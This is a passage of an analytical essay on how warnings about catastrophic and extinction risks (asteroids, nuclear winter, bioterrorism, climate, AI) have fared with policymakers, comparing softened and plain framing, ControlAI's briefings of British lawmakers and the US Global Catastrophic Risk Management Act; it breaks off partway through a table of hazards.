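Asteroid researchers had been laughed at, but officials threatened the funding of nuclear winter researchers. One scientist told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that a NASA administrator called him the night before a conference in 1982 and told him not to present his unpublished findings. Another said that the Defense Nuclear Agency had withdrawn a grant because the research "supported nuclear winter theory". An interviewee who stayed out of policy had expected ridicule and a loss of professional standing if he got involved,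 and speaking out seemed "suicidal" for a junior scientist. The interviewees were recalling these events 35 years later, and all were on one side of the dispute. Still, the first two accounts describe specific acts by different agencies, which makes them stronger evidence than a general sense of hostility.

Other scientists disputed how severe the cooling would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the first models had exaggerated the cooling and that "nuclear autumn" was a better name. They still expected serious effects, but many readers took their argument to mean that the whole theory was shaky. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that a series of large official studies weakened the most extreme predictions but supported the general finding that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer"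 but did not directly deny that the planet might cool. He argued that nobody knew enough to say.

Ross thinks the dispute was so bitter because of what the theory implied for strategy. If the smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, the threat of a first strike loses much of its force. The Reagan administration was then building up its nuclear forces, and the weapons laboratories stood to gain from the buildup. Ross plainly sympathizes with the university scientists, but the division he describes is easy to observe. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned them.

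The theory of nuclear winter reached some foreign leaders. An interviewee remembered that it had alarmed delegates at the United Nations in 1989, especially those whose countries had expected to stay out of a superpower war. Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that nuclear winter had influenced his decisions on nuclear weapons, though he also had economic reasons to want fewer of them. When the Cold War ended, most scientists and policymakers turned to other subjects. Research resumed in 2007 with studies of smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. About ten years later, the weapons laboratories began studying nuclear winter again.

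In 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every step, from how much would burn to how societies would cope. Most studies found that a large mass of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but their estimates of how much soot would get there differed. The committee recommended that government agencies organise projects to compare the models. It left out radioactive fallout, as Congress had asked, so the report does not estimate the total harm. The committee mostly avoided judging whether the weapons laboratories' studies were better than the other side's, even though the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the laboratories, paid for the report.

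That report came 42 years after the papers in *Science*. Officials who want to raise the subject now have a respectable document to cite, but they still have no office to send it to. Ross notes that the Defense Department's existing assessments cover only the immediate military effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

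### Bioterrorism before and after the letters

The people who warned about biological weapons had firmer evidence, because governments had built the weapons and cults had tried to use them. In the early 1990s American intelligence officials learned that the Soviet Union had run a vast programme despite having ratified the treaty that banned it, and UN inspectors found another in Iraq. In 1984 a cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant food and made 751 people ill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1995 it killed 12 people in Tokyo with nerve gas.

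The people whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed about this period mostly described indifference, and few described being laughed at. Members of Congress cared about their own districts and thought an attack improbable, while many doctors thought the subject was a matter for soldiers and the police. Some public health experts feared that preparing for biological weapons would make the weapons seem acceptable or persuade an enemy that the United States planned to use its own.

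D. A. Henderson set out to get bioterrorism taken seriously. He had run the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox and held senior federal posts, so both doctors and officials knew him. In 1998 he founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins. He and his allies used simple props. One ally carried a bottle of harmless white powder into meetings with politicians to show how easily anthrax could pass through security. William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten a city. One interviewee called this demonstration "transformative".

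In June 2001 Henderson's centre helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which national security experts and officials worked through a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. Other groups have since used the same format for AI. Interviewees called such exercises particularly influential, but some of them had organised these efforts, as had the centre that published their comments. Nobody can tell what Dark Winter would have achieved on its own, either, because the real attacks began three months later.

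From mid-September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to the offices of two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. One interviewee thought the letters had done more to raise awareness than all his own work. His account is more convincing than most of the testimony because he was giving up credit. Another had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff until 12 September, when members of Congress started calling him. That was before anyone knew about the letters, so the previous day's hijackings must account for some of the change.

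Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in 2004 to speed up the development of drugs and vaccines against biological attack, and a broader preparedness law in 2006. The Bush and Obama administrations largely supported the spending. Critics complained that it took money from basic research and from diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria that were already killing large numbers of people. Despite the funding, few members of Congress seem to have really understood biological threats. One interviewee reported that Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, put the number at about five.

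The attack that led to these laws also differed from the one in the exercise. Smallpox spreads from person to person and could have caused a catastrophe, whereas anthrax doesn't spread that way, and the letters killed five people. Congress was reacting to proof that somebody would use a biological weapon, but the letters provided no new evidence about whether such a weapon could threaten a whole country, let alone humanity.

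### Climate change as a "threat multiplier"

Scientists described climate change as a security problem long before retired military officers did. In June 1988, during an unusually hot summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. The same year, several hundred scientists met in Toronto and called changes in the atmosphere a major threat to international security. Press coverage soared, then declined as people forgot the heat. Industry also fought back. In the 1990s, conservative American think tanks tried to discredit the case for climate change in 159 of the 224 publications examined in one study, which Schoch-Spana and colleagues cite.

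In 2003 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied what an abrupt change in climate would mean for the United States. In 2007 a board of retired officers at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation close to the Navy, wrote that climate change could act as a "threat multiplier" in unstable regions, meaning that drought, hunger and migration make existing conflicts worse. The phrase suited military readers because it presented climate change as an added danger in places where they might already have to fight. They did not have to treat the weather as an enemy or protect anyone new.

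The Pentagon added climate change to its main planning review in 2010, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Pentagon Dumps Climate Crusade 'Crap' For Combat Comeback*. For a time, both parties accepted the threat. In 2017 a Republican-controlled Congress declared climate change a direct threat to national security, as the *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Climate Readiness* from Senator Duckworth's office points out. James Mattis, President Trump's first defence secretary, said it required a response from the whole government. The armed forces had practical reasons to agree. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* reports that extreme heat and other effects of warming had sidelined more than 10,000 troops since 2018 and that floods had damaged bases.

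The reversal took a few weeks. Early in 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would no longer do "climate change crap", according to Axios' *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military* (2025). His department cancelled studies of how climate change affects conflict. He then ordered officials to check mission statements and planning documents for references to climate change. That year's annual threat assessment by the intelligence agencies also omitted the subject, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. National Security Heads Turn Away from Climate Research as Threats Mount*.

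Hegseth's order still allowed the armed forces to protect bases against extreme weather and to assess how weather would affect operations, according to Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning*. As written, then, the department dropped the idea behind "threat multiplier", that warming would help to cause wars, but kept the parts about runways and buildings. The cuts may have gone further in practice, since Floodlight reports that Pentagon leaders also abandoned plans for adapting to climate change. Will Rogers, who advised the Army on climate under President Biden, warned that officers might now avoid planning for extreme weather at all. He added that the military designs its buildings to last 50 years, during which the climate will change.

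Climate change was easy to remove partly because the parties had come to disagree about it, and partly because little of its position had the force of law. The 2017 declaration expressed only the "sense of Congress", which is not binding. Some supporters may also have asked for too much. Bret Strogen, who advised the Army on energy during Trump's first term, told Scientific American that preparing for floods and drought was the department's job but cutting emissions was not, and that the climate push might have made the programmes a target. RedState's *Pete Hegseth Drives the Stake Through Climate Change Driving Defense Policy* (2025), a partisan article that welcomed the change, also revived old worst cases by pointing readers to the scenarios for 2025 that the 2003 study had treated as reasonable.

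### Which factors recur?

| | Asteroids | Nuclear winter | Bioterrorism | Climate as a security issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | The extinction of the dinosaurs | Computer models of smoke | Secret state programmes, attacks by cults | Measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature |
| Resistance | Laughter | Lost grants, charges of bias | Indifference, medical taboos | Industry lobbying, party politics |
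| Allies in security institutions | Air Force officers, weapons laboratories | Hardly any | A serving defence secretary | Retired officers, later some defence secretaries |
| Triggering event | Jupiter in 1994, Chelyabinsk in 2013 | None | The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters | No single event |
| Result | A survey, an office, a test mission | Official studies | Two laws and a large budget | A place in defence plans |
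| Did it last? | Yes, though short of money | Lapsed around 1990, revived from 2007 | Yes, under presidents of both parties | Mostly removed in 2025 |

A dramatic event preceded both lasting successes, but similar events had little effect at other times. The salmonella attack in Oregon affected 34 times as many people as the anthrax letters but did not make bioterrorism a national priority. One difference is that the letters reached senators and journalists. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia, and it might have destroyed St Petersburg if it had arrived five hours later, but no government began a survey. Astronomers have seen at least ten more objects hit Jupiter since 1994, and none of those impacts led to a new programme.

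When an event did matter, somebody already had a plan and the means to carry it out. Before the comet struck Jupiter, NASA had a costed proposal for an asteroid survey, and computers and electronic cameras had made such a survey practical, which it was not in 1908. Henderson's centre had been drawing up medical countermeasures for three years when the letters arrived. The events were also only part of the cause, since Congress had asked for the asteroid plan three years before the comet. An AI incident may likewise not be enough to settle the argument about AI.

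Allies inside the security institutions helped in three of the cases, but climate change shows that such allies can't guarantee a lasting result. The clearest difference between the two successes and the other two cases is whether anyone powerful stood to lose. A search for asteroids threatened nobody's income or strategy. Biodefence had critics among doctors and scientists, but it brought new money to the agencies involved. Nuclear winter undermined the case for a first strike, and action on climate change threatened companies that sell fossil fuels.

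Teller took part in two of these disputes. He argued that the science of nuclear winter was too uncertain to guide policy, but later supported a programme to practise deflecting asteroids with nuclear weapons before anyone had found an asteroid on course to hit Earth. Both positions favoured more work on weapons. This suggests that an expert who calls a danger too speculative may be objecting to the proposed remedy. It doesn't prove that Teller was insincere, and he changed his mind about small asteroids when astronomers showed him better evidence.

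Four cases are very few for testing so many explanations. A factor that makes no difference, and is present in half of all cases by chance, would still have a 1 in 16 probability of matching all four outcomes. Checking six such factors gives a chance of 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32 percent, of finding at least one perfect match. The point about powerful losers is plausible because it explains how each dispute went, but the table alone is poor evidence for it.

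The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Schoch-Spana and colleagues picked warnings whose leading figures were influential, still alive and available for interview, and asteroids are in the table because the story is well known. Warnings that nobody took up are missing. If 50 groups with friends in the armed forces each warned of a different danger, and only five got a government office to deal with it, a study of those five would find military friends every time. It might then recommend such friends to everybody, although 45 of the 50 groups that had them failed.

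A fairer test would start with every danger that witnesses raised before Congress in a single year, such as 1992, and trace what happened to each. It would still miss people who never asked to testify because they feared ridicule.

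## Is it better to soften the language or to speak of extinction plainly?

People who expect ridicule for talking about extinction can describe the danger in terms that officials already use, or they can say "extinction" anyway. Campaigners have tried both, and each side reports that its own approach works. Nobody seems to have briefed two similar groups of officials in the two ways and compared what they did next, so the evidence comes from interviews, campaigners' own records and a survey of the public.

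### New words or a new subject

A translation strategy replaces the field's terms with the audience's own, such as "tail end risk", which one policymaker suggested to Nathan and Hyams. Sometimes only the words change. An analyst who says "engineered pandemic" instead of "global catastrophic biological risk" still means a virus that somebody made, and more people will understand her.

Softening sometimes changes the subject as well as the wording. A campaigner who fears that AI will kill everyone may talk to a minister about deepfakes or lost jobs, because those are easier to raise. The minister then learns nothing about the danger the campaigner has in mind. People who argue about softening often confuse changing the subject with using milder words, although changing the subject is much harder to defend.

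Some softer phrases get attention but can mislead. An official who hears that AI could cause "a national security emergency" will probably listen, but she may picture a foreign cyber-attack rather than a machine that nobody can switch off. The speaker would then have to correct that impression.

### "Pandemic" as a stand-in

Schoch-Spana and colleagues make the most detailed case for translation. In 2017 they held telephone interviews with 44 experts from 11 countries, including biologists, doctors, plague historians and security specialists. They asked what counts as a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), how to prevent or contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively.

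They disagreed about what the term meant. One said that anything below 5 billion deaths was terrible but not existential, while others counted malaria and HIV, which kill millions of people more slowly. Most gave natural outbreaks as examples, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Those who named engineered pathogens thought these were more likely to do permanent damage, since humanity has recovered from every natural pandemic so far.

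The name drew more criticism than praise. One admirer found no redundant words in it. Critics called it a mouthful, doubted it would translate, or feared that listeners would "roll their eyes" at another prediction of the apocalypse. Some warned that a special term for rare catastrophes could look like a "boutique interest of the developed world" to countries where malaria and tuberculosis kill children every day.

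When asked for a better term, interviewees most often suggested "pandemic", so Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommended the word as a stand-in for the whole category. They also advised speakers to present the problem as solvable, propose specific steps, and use mid-range scenarios instead of the most extreme ones. Above all, they advised pointing out the everyday benefits, the interviewees' most frequent suggestion for winning people's interest. For example, a health system that copes better with cholera will also cope better with a new disease.

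Several interviewees thought that national security officials would need less persuading, and saw them as natural allies because of their "tolerance for thinking about worst-case catastrophes". The interviewees expected these officials to respond better to arguments about unstable borders than to figures for sickness and death. If so, a speaker can be plain with a defence ministry about the scale of a disaster, but should explain what it would do to states.

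The advice rests on interviewees' predictions of what would persuade other people, and nobody tried the recommended wording on an official. The word "pandemic" also brings natural outbreaks to mind, as the experts' own examples showed, and since 2020 it must remind most people of Covid-19, which they survived. Schoch-Spana and colleagues warned that thinking only of natural diseases could leave society unprepared for designed ones, yet they recommended the word most likely to encourage that thinking.

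### Catastrophic AI and two renamed institutes

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) reframes AI risk for security professionals as catastrophic rather than existential. It sorts crises by how much of the state has to respond. Local authorities deal with an emergency and regional ones with a disaster. A catastrophe needs the highest levels of government, which cannot manage it at first, and an existential event would overwhelm every state. CNAS thought catastrophic risks were being overlooked amid arguments about bias and extinction. Its examples were AI-assisted biological weapons, a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons.

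An official can use this scale without having a view on the far future, and can see from it roughly who is responsible for each kind of crisis. The examples are all versions of dangers that Washington already takes seriously. But the meaning of "catastrophic" has changed, since a financial collapse confined to the United States could qualify even though civilisation would continue elsewhere. Loss of control, which worries extinction researchers most, is now only one item in a list of technical problems.

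CNAS also judged that an AI catastrophe was especially likely to begin in China, because the Communist Party was rushing to develop AI and habitually censored news of accidents. That may be right, but it also casts China as the kind of foreign adversary security analysts are used to, and a reader could come away more eager to get ahead of China in AI than to make AI safer anywhere. CNAS's own recommendations were more careful, and included better testing of AI models and joint measures with allies.

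The British government also changed its vocabulary in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems, the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

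In June 2025 America's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that neither would hold innovators back any longer. The centre would still examine demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

The two changes are poor evidence that translation protects the subject. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" and kept the work, whereas the American government dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security". The British change also didn't stop ministers from discussing the larger danger. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that February that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recommends using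 such official statements when raising the subject with politicians.

### The case for saying it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think softening the language backfires. Soares gives four reasons in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online material.

His first argument is about honesty. People who argue about a danger they privately consider secondary tend to make a slightly odd case for it, and listeners conclude they are confused or hiding something. This is a problem for a campaigner who changes the subject, but not for an analyst who sincerely thinks biological attack is the more pressing danger, or for a virologist who says "pandemic" because it is shorter.

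Soares, who has talked to elected officials since mid-2023, also says they take the direct argument better than people expect. He recalls dinners where other guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism and a sitting politician replied that his own fears were much worse. The politician worried that AI capable of improving itself could arrive within three years and wipe out humanity. The other guests had underestimated him, but politicians who accept a dinner invitation about AI are probably more worried than their colleagues.

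The third reason is that measures against lesser harms do not prevent the main one. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping terrorists will not stop a company from building a superintelligent system. Soares grants some overlap, but how much there is depends on the remedy one favors. He wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, and few smaller measures contribute to that. Someone who thinks compulsory testing would remove much of the danger can welcome it even if a minister introduces it to prevent terrorism.

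Finally, time may be short. The heads of AI companies talk of systems that will outperform human AI researchers within one to four years, so Soares thinks there is no time to lead officials gradually from familiar problems to strange ones. But if there is time for only one meeting, it also matters more that the minister doesn't take the speaker for a crank, because the speaker won't get a second chance.

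The evidence for all this is Soares and Yudkowsky's own experience, and they disclaim expertise in politics. They say that friends spent years raising smaller problems in Washington without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. By the same standard, their approach had not yet worked either. Soares admits that officials who agreed with them lacked the power to act. The book did receive praise from former security officials, among others.

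A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, speaks of extinction plainly in a passage headed "Extinction Risk". It argues that even with people in command of nuclear weapons, the world has needed luck as well as statecraft to avoid disaster for eighty years, and that it cannot count on the same luck with a technology outside human control. The comparison puts the reasoning in terms familiar to military readers without softening the claim. The commentary's publication shows that an editor was willing to publish the argument, but not how officers received it.

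### What happened in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, has tried the direct approach on a larger scale. Its staff began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that they had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only. About 42 percent of the sample were members of the House of Commons, 35 percent were from the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

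ControlAI asked each lawmaker it met to support a short public statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. When it showed the wording to some staffers and MPs beforehand, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. Of the politicians ControlAI met who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed after a meeting. lgonza and the post's co-author disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

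The most useful result is that someone tested the early advisers' prediction in this case and found it wrong. Like the policymaker with the imaginary general, the advisers had predicted that other people would be contemptuous.

It is less clear what persuaded the signatories. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5 percent would give only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come by another route, such as email. García Martínez remembers the first ten supporters as the hardest to win, because signing seemed riskier when nobody else had. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and the numbers rose faster, roughly as Granovetter's thresholds would predict. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

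The parliamentarians ControlAI met were not a random sample. García Martínez first looked for those with an interest in AI, found this slow, and then wrote to others without an introduction. She followed up persistently and asked everyone she met to suggest a colleague. Those who gave her 45 minutes were presumably more open to the subject than those who never replied. They were also legislators, many of whom knew little about AI, rather than security officials with budgets and professional doctrines to defend.

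The statement is also milder than the campaign's reputation suggests. According to its first sentence, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A politician can sign that without believing extinction is likely. The rest is close to the language of security policy: superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and Britain should deliver the binding regulation it has promised.

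The attribution to experts is deliberate. García Martínez says that in her experience, when she says only that AI could cause extinction, politicians ask "How so?", and she lacks the authority to answer. If she hands them the list of signatories instead, they start reading the names. ControlAI therefore tested the word "extinction" together with famous names, a security argument and a moderate request, and had no comparison group that heard a softer version.

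lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gathered 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or some 45 a year, while ControlAI's rate works out at about 94 a year. But Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, and ControlAI has won nothing comparable. Its supporters have held debates and tabled an amendment on emergency shutdown powers. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, but private members' bills very rarely become law.

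### What moves the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about ordinary voters. The researchers want governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but argue that talking about it directly is a poor way to build public pressure. They reason that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these effects from research on other subjects.

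Their own experiment is more direct. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message came up about 3.3 times per person (15 × 4 / 18).

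Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups.

This method ranks messages but cannot show how many people each one would persuade. The top-ranked message might persuade hardly anyone to sign a petition, or even the lowest-ranked might persuade a useful minority. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist, pulled down the average for mental health.

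Little of this carries over to security officials. The study did not examine them as a group, and nobody wants them to sign a petition. People who plan for nuclear war are also unlikely to avoid the subject of mass death as other people do. The finding about personal relevance may carry over in a different form, because an official will ask what a danger has to do with her own department. The one faint clue in the results is that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a security-minded outlook, but voting for a party is very different from working in a defence ministry.

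The survey matters more for legislators, who have to think about voters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will produce rules that also reduce the larger danger. For instance, public alarm about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that this alarm could also lead only to age limits for chatbots. Soares would expect the second outcome, and neither side has a completed case to cite.

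### Two minutes on engineered pandemics

The two approaches are easier to compare for pandemics, because measures against ordinary and designed diseases overlap more. In the two briefings below, an analyst addresses a minister who can move money and propose laws. The briefings, including their programmes and costs, are invented, and each takes about two minutes to read aloud slowly.

The softened version follows the advice of Schoch-Spana and colleagues:

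> Minister, there will be another serious pandemic. In 2020 a virus put an American aircraft carrier out of action for weeks, even though most of the sailors who caught it were young and recovered. The next one may be influenza. It may also come from a laboratory, by accident or on purpose, because the tools for altering viruses are getting cheaper. In the first few days we would not know which, and our first steps would be the same. At the moment we would probably notice an outbreak on a base only after many people were ill. We would like to test the waste water at twenty bases and ten airports, for £30 million a year. In an ordinary winter, commanders would learn about a week earlier that flu was spreading, so they could protect a ship's crew before it sailed. In a bad year, we could start work on a vaccine sooner. We would also like to keep one vaccine factory running between emergencies.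 It can make the seasonal flu vaccine, which would keep the staff in practice and the machines in working order. The health ministry has offered to pay half. If you decide by March, we can have the first sites working before next winter, and by the spring you will be able to see whether they gave us that extra week.

The plain version starts from the worst case:

> Minister, somebody could one day build a virus that kills most people, and possibly everyone. No natural disease has done that. One reason is that a virus that kills quickly has less time to spread, but a person designing one could try to get round that limit. I can't give you a reliable probability, but I think the chance in any one year is small and growing, because more people can do this kind of work every year. A vaccine might come too late. Before it arrived, the people who run our power stations and water supply would be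 dead, ill or afraid to come to work, and many others would die because those services had stopped. I am asking for a law that makes companies check every order for synthetic DNA and who placed it, an independent panel to approve any experiment that could make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and good reusable masks for two million essential workers, which at £30 each would cost £60 million. Some biologists will object, and a few will have a fair point about research we would lose. These measures won't make next winter's flu any milder, and if they work, nobody will be able to prove to you that they were worth the money. I am still asking because, if we wait for such a virus to show us we need them, we might not survive it.

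The softened briefing is easier for a minister to accept. The minister doesn't need an opinion about extinction, shares the cost with another department, and will have a result to show within a year. A later government would also have a reason to keep the programme, because flu comes back every winter.

The two versions lead to different policies, however.

| Measure | Value in an ordinary winter | Value against an engineered pandemic | Briefing that justifies it |
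|---|---|---|---|
| Waste-water testing | Earlier warning of flu | Earlier warning, if the tests can pick up an unknown virus | Either |
| A vaccine factory in regular use | Makes the seasonal vaccine | High, if essential services last until the vaccine is ready | Mainly the softened one |
| Checks on DNA orders | None | Makes a virus harder to build | The plain one |
| Approval of risky experiments | None | Fewer dangerous viruses to escape or copy | The plain one |
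| Masks for essential workers | Small | Keeps power and water running | The plain one |

A minister could believe the softened briefing and still see no reason to check DNA orders, since checking them does nothing to prevent seasonal flu. She would also judge the factory by the demand for flu vaccine. A minority of the experts in the Johns Hopkins interviews foresaw this problem. One compared softening the language to preparing for a rainy day in Florida when a hurricane might come. Another said that if people "routinize" catastrophic risk, nobody will fund work on it or take it seriously.

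A briefing that speaks plainly of extinction makes a case for prevention but also creates opponents, as warnings about nuclear winter and climate change did. Biologists would lose some experiments and companies would pay for checks. The briefing also depends on a probability that the analyst cannot supply, and a sceptical minister could end the meeting over that.

The choice of language should therefore depend on the measure being proposed. For waste-water testing, the softened version is honest and sufficient, and mentioning extinction would add risk for no benefit. A proper case for checks on DNA orders has to explain what a designed virus might do. An analyst who wants to combine the two approaches could give the softened briefing and add one sentence saying that an engineered virus could be far worse than Covid-19 and might kill most of humanity. Even if she leaves that sentence out,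 she should be ready to say it, because the minister may ask how bad it could get. If she dodges that question, Soares's point about honesty applies to her too.

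## What have laws and official risk assessments achieved?

An analyst who tells a minister that a virus could kill most of humanity takes less personal risk if a law requires her department to report on the subject. The US Congress passed such a law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, in December 2022, and the assessment it led to came out almost two years later. Britain has published a register of national risks since 2008, though its methods are poorly suited to assessing extinction risks.

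### A duty in place of an interest

When an official chooses to study global catastrophic risk, colleagues may wonder what sort of person she is. If Congress has ordered the study, they learn nothing about her from her work on it, because she is doing what people expect of someone in her position. She can also ask another agency for data without explaining why she cares.

Granovetter's model suggests that requiring one official to write the assessment could lead her colleagues to speak up too. She will speak whatever they do, and in the quieter of the two invented departments, one extra speaker was enough to end the silence.

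A legal duty to assess risks gets a department talking about them only if the official responsible discusses them with her colleagues. If she hires a contractor and files the report, the department has met its obligation, but its staff discuss the risks no more than before. A legal duty also doesn't prevent ridicule. Asteroid defence was still met with scepticism at budget hearings nine years after Congress asked NASA for a search plan.

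There is a little evidence that officials working under the new law were willing to be associated with the subject. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis et al., 2024) from RAND, and it thanks six staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) by name for advice on "managing the threats of global civilization collapse and human extinction". The policymaker who feared looking like a doomsday prepper might not have welcomed such a credit. But planning for disasters is already the job of FEMA's staff, so they may never have found the subject embarrassing.

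### From an intelligence report to an Act of Congress

The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the American government, has published its *Global Trends* reports since the late 1990s. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, was the first to describe existential risk, according to Willis and colleagues. It listed runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war among the dangers people could bring on themselves, and described such events as hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. Two years later, reporters in the White House press room laughed at a question about runaway AI.

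In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk. The accompanying report from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cites just two publications to show why the bill was needed. One is *Global Trends 2040*, an intelligence report that RAND later quoted too, and the other comes from the Global Challenges Foundation, which is part of the field. Each official mention made the next one easier, the reverse of Price's reputation trap, but none added evidence about how likely the dangers are.

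The committee approved the bill by voice vote that August, and a second senator from each party soon joined as a cosponsor. In October a senator proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022). The text became law on 23 December as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023.

The Act passed as part of the annual defence bill, which covered the whole of the armed forces, so a vote for the bill is almost no evidence of a member's view on human extinction. Two former congressmen have publicly backed the Act, but most members never had to take a position on it. This is a convenient way to pass a law on a subject that attracts ridicule, but it also leaves the law with few committed defenders.

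The text lost several provisions on the way, most of them by October.

| | Committee's bill | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, supported by a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
| Intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence sits on the committee | Absent from the list of partners, though the Secretary may add others |
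| Survival of government | A report on whether existing plans are adequate | No such report |
| Publication | An unclassified assessment and a public strategy, with classified parts allowed | No duty to publish either |

The loss of the committee probably matters most, because responsibility for these dangers is divided among many agencies. A committee led jointly by the President's representative and a FEMA official could have pressed the Pentagon for help. The Secretary of Homeland Security has to ask for that help, because the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the work.

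### What the Act requires

The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no minimum number of deaths, which avoids the dispute over thresholds. It defined existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, which leaves out Bostrom's other cases, including the technologically stagnant society that Cremer and Kemp used as their example.

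The Secretary must send Congress an assessment within a year of the Act and every ten years after that. It must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade. These requirements counter the habits that keep the subject out of ordinary planning. The hypothetical 1-in-1,000-a-year danger, which an official could safely ignore during a two-year posting, has about a 3 percent chance of occurring over 30 years.

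The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the government's interagency operational plans, setting out a strategy for providing civilians with food, water, shelter and basic health care after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can give little help because they are fighting or for other reasons. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

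Few emergency planners would normally start from assumptions as bleak as these, which come close to what researchers mean by the collapse of civilisation. Yet an official can work with them without any view about future generations, because the people to be protected are the "civilian population of the United States". Congress ordered an assessment of dangers to humanity and a plan for Americans, so it did not change the usual referent object of security policy.

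### Six hazards and few probabilities

RAND announced the finished assessment on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The researchers had searched databases for unclassified studies of six hazards and summarised what they found. For each hazard, they asked how it could arise, what effects it would have, how good the evidence was, and what people could do about it. Besides deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, economies, governments and human wellbeing, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop a society from working.

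| Hazard | What RAND reported about likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Steady | Good on past eruptions, weak on timing and global effects |
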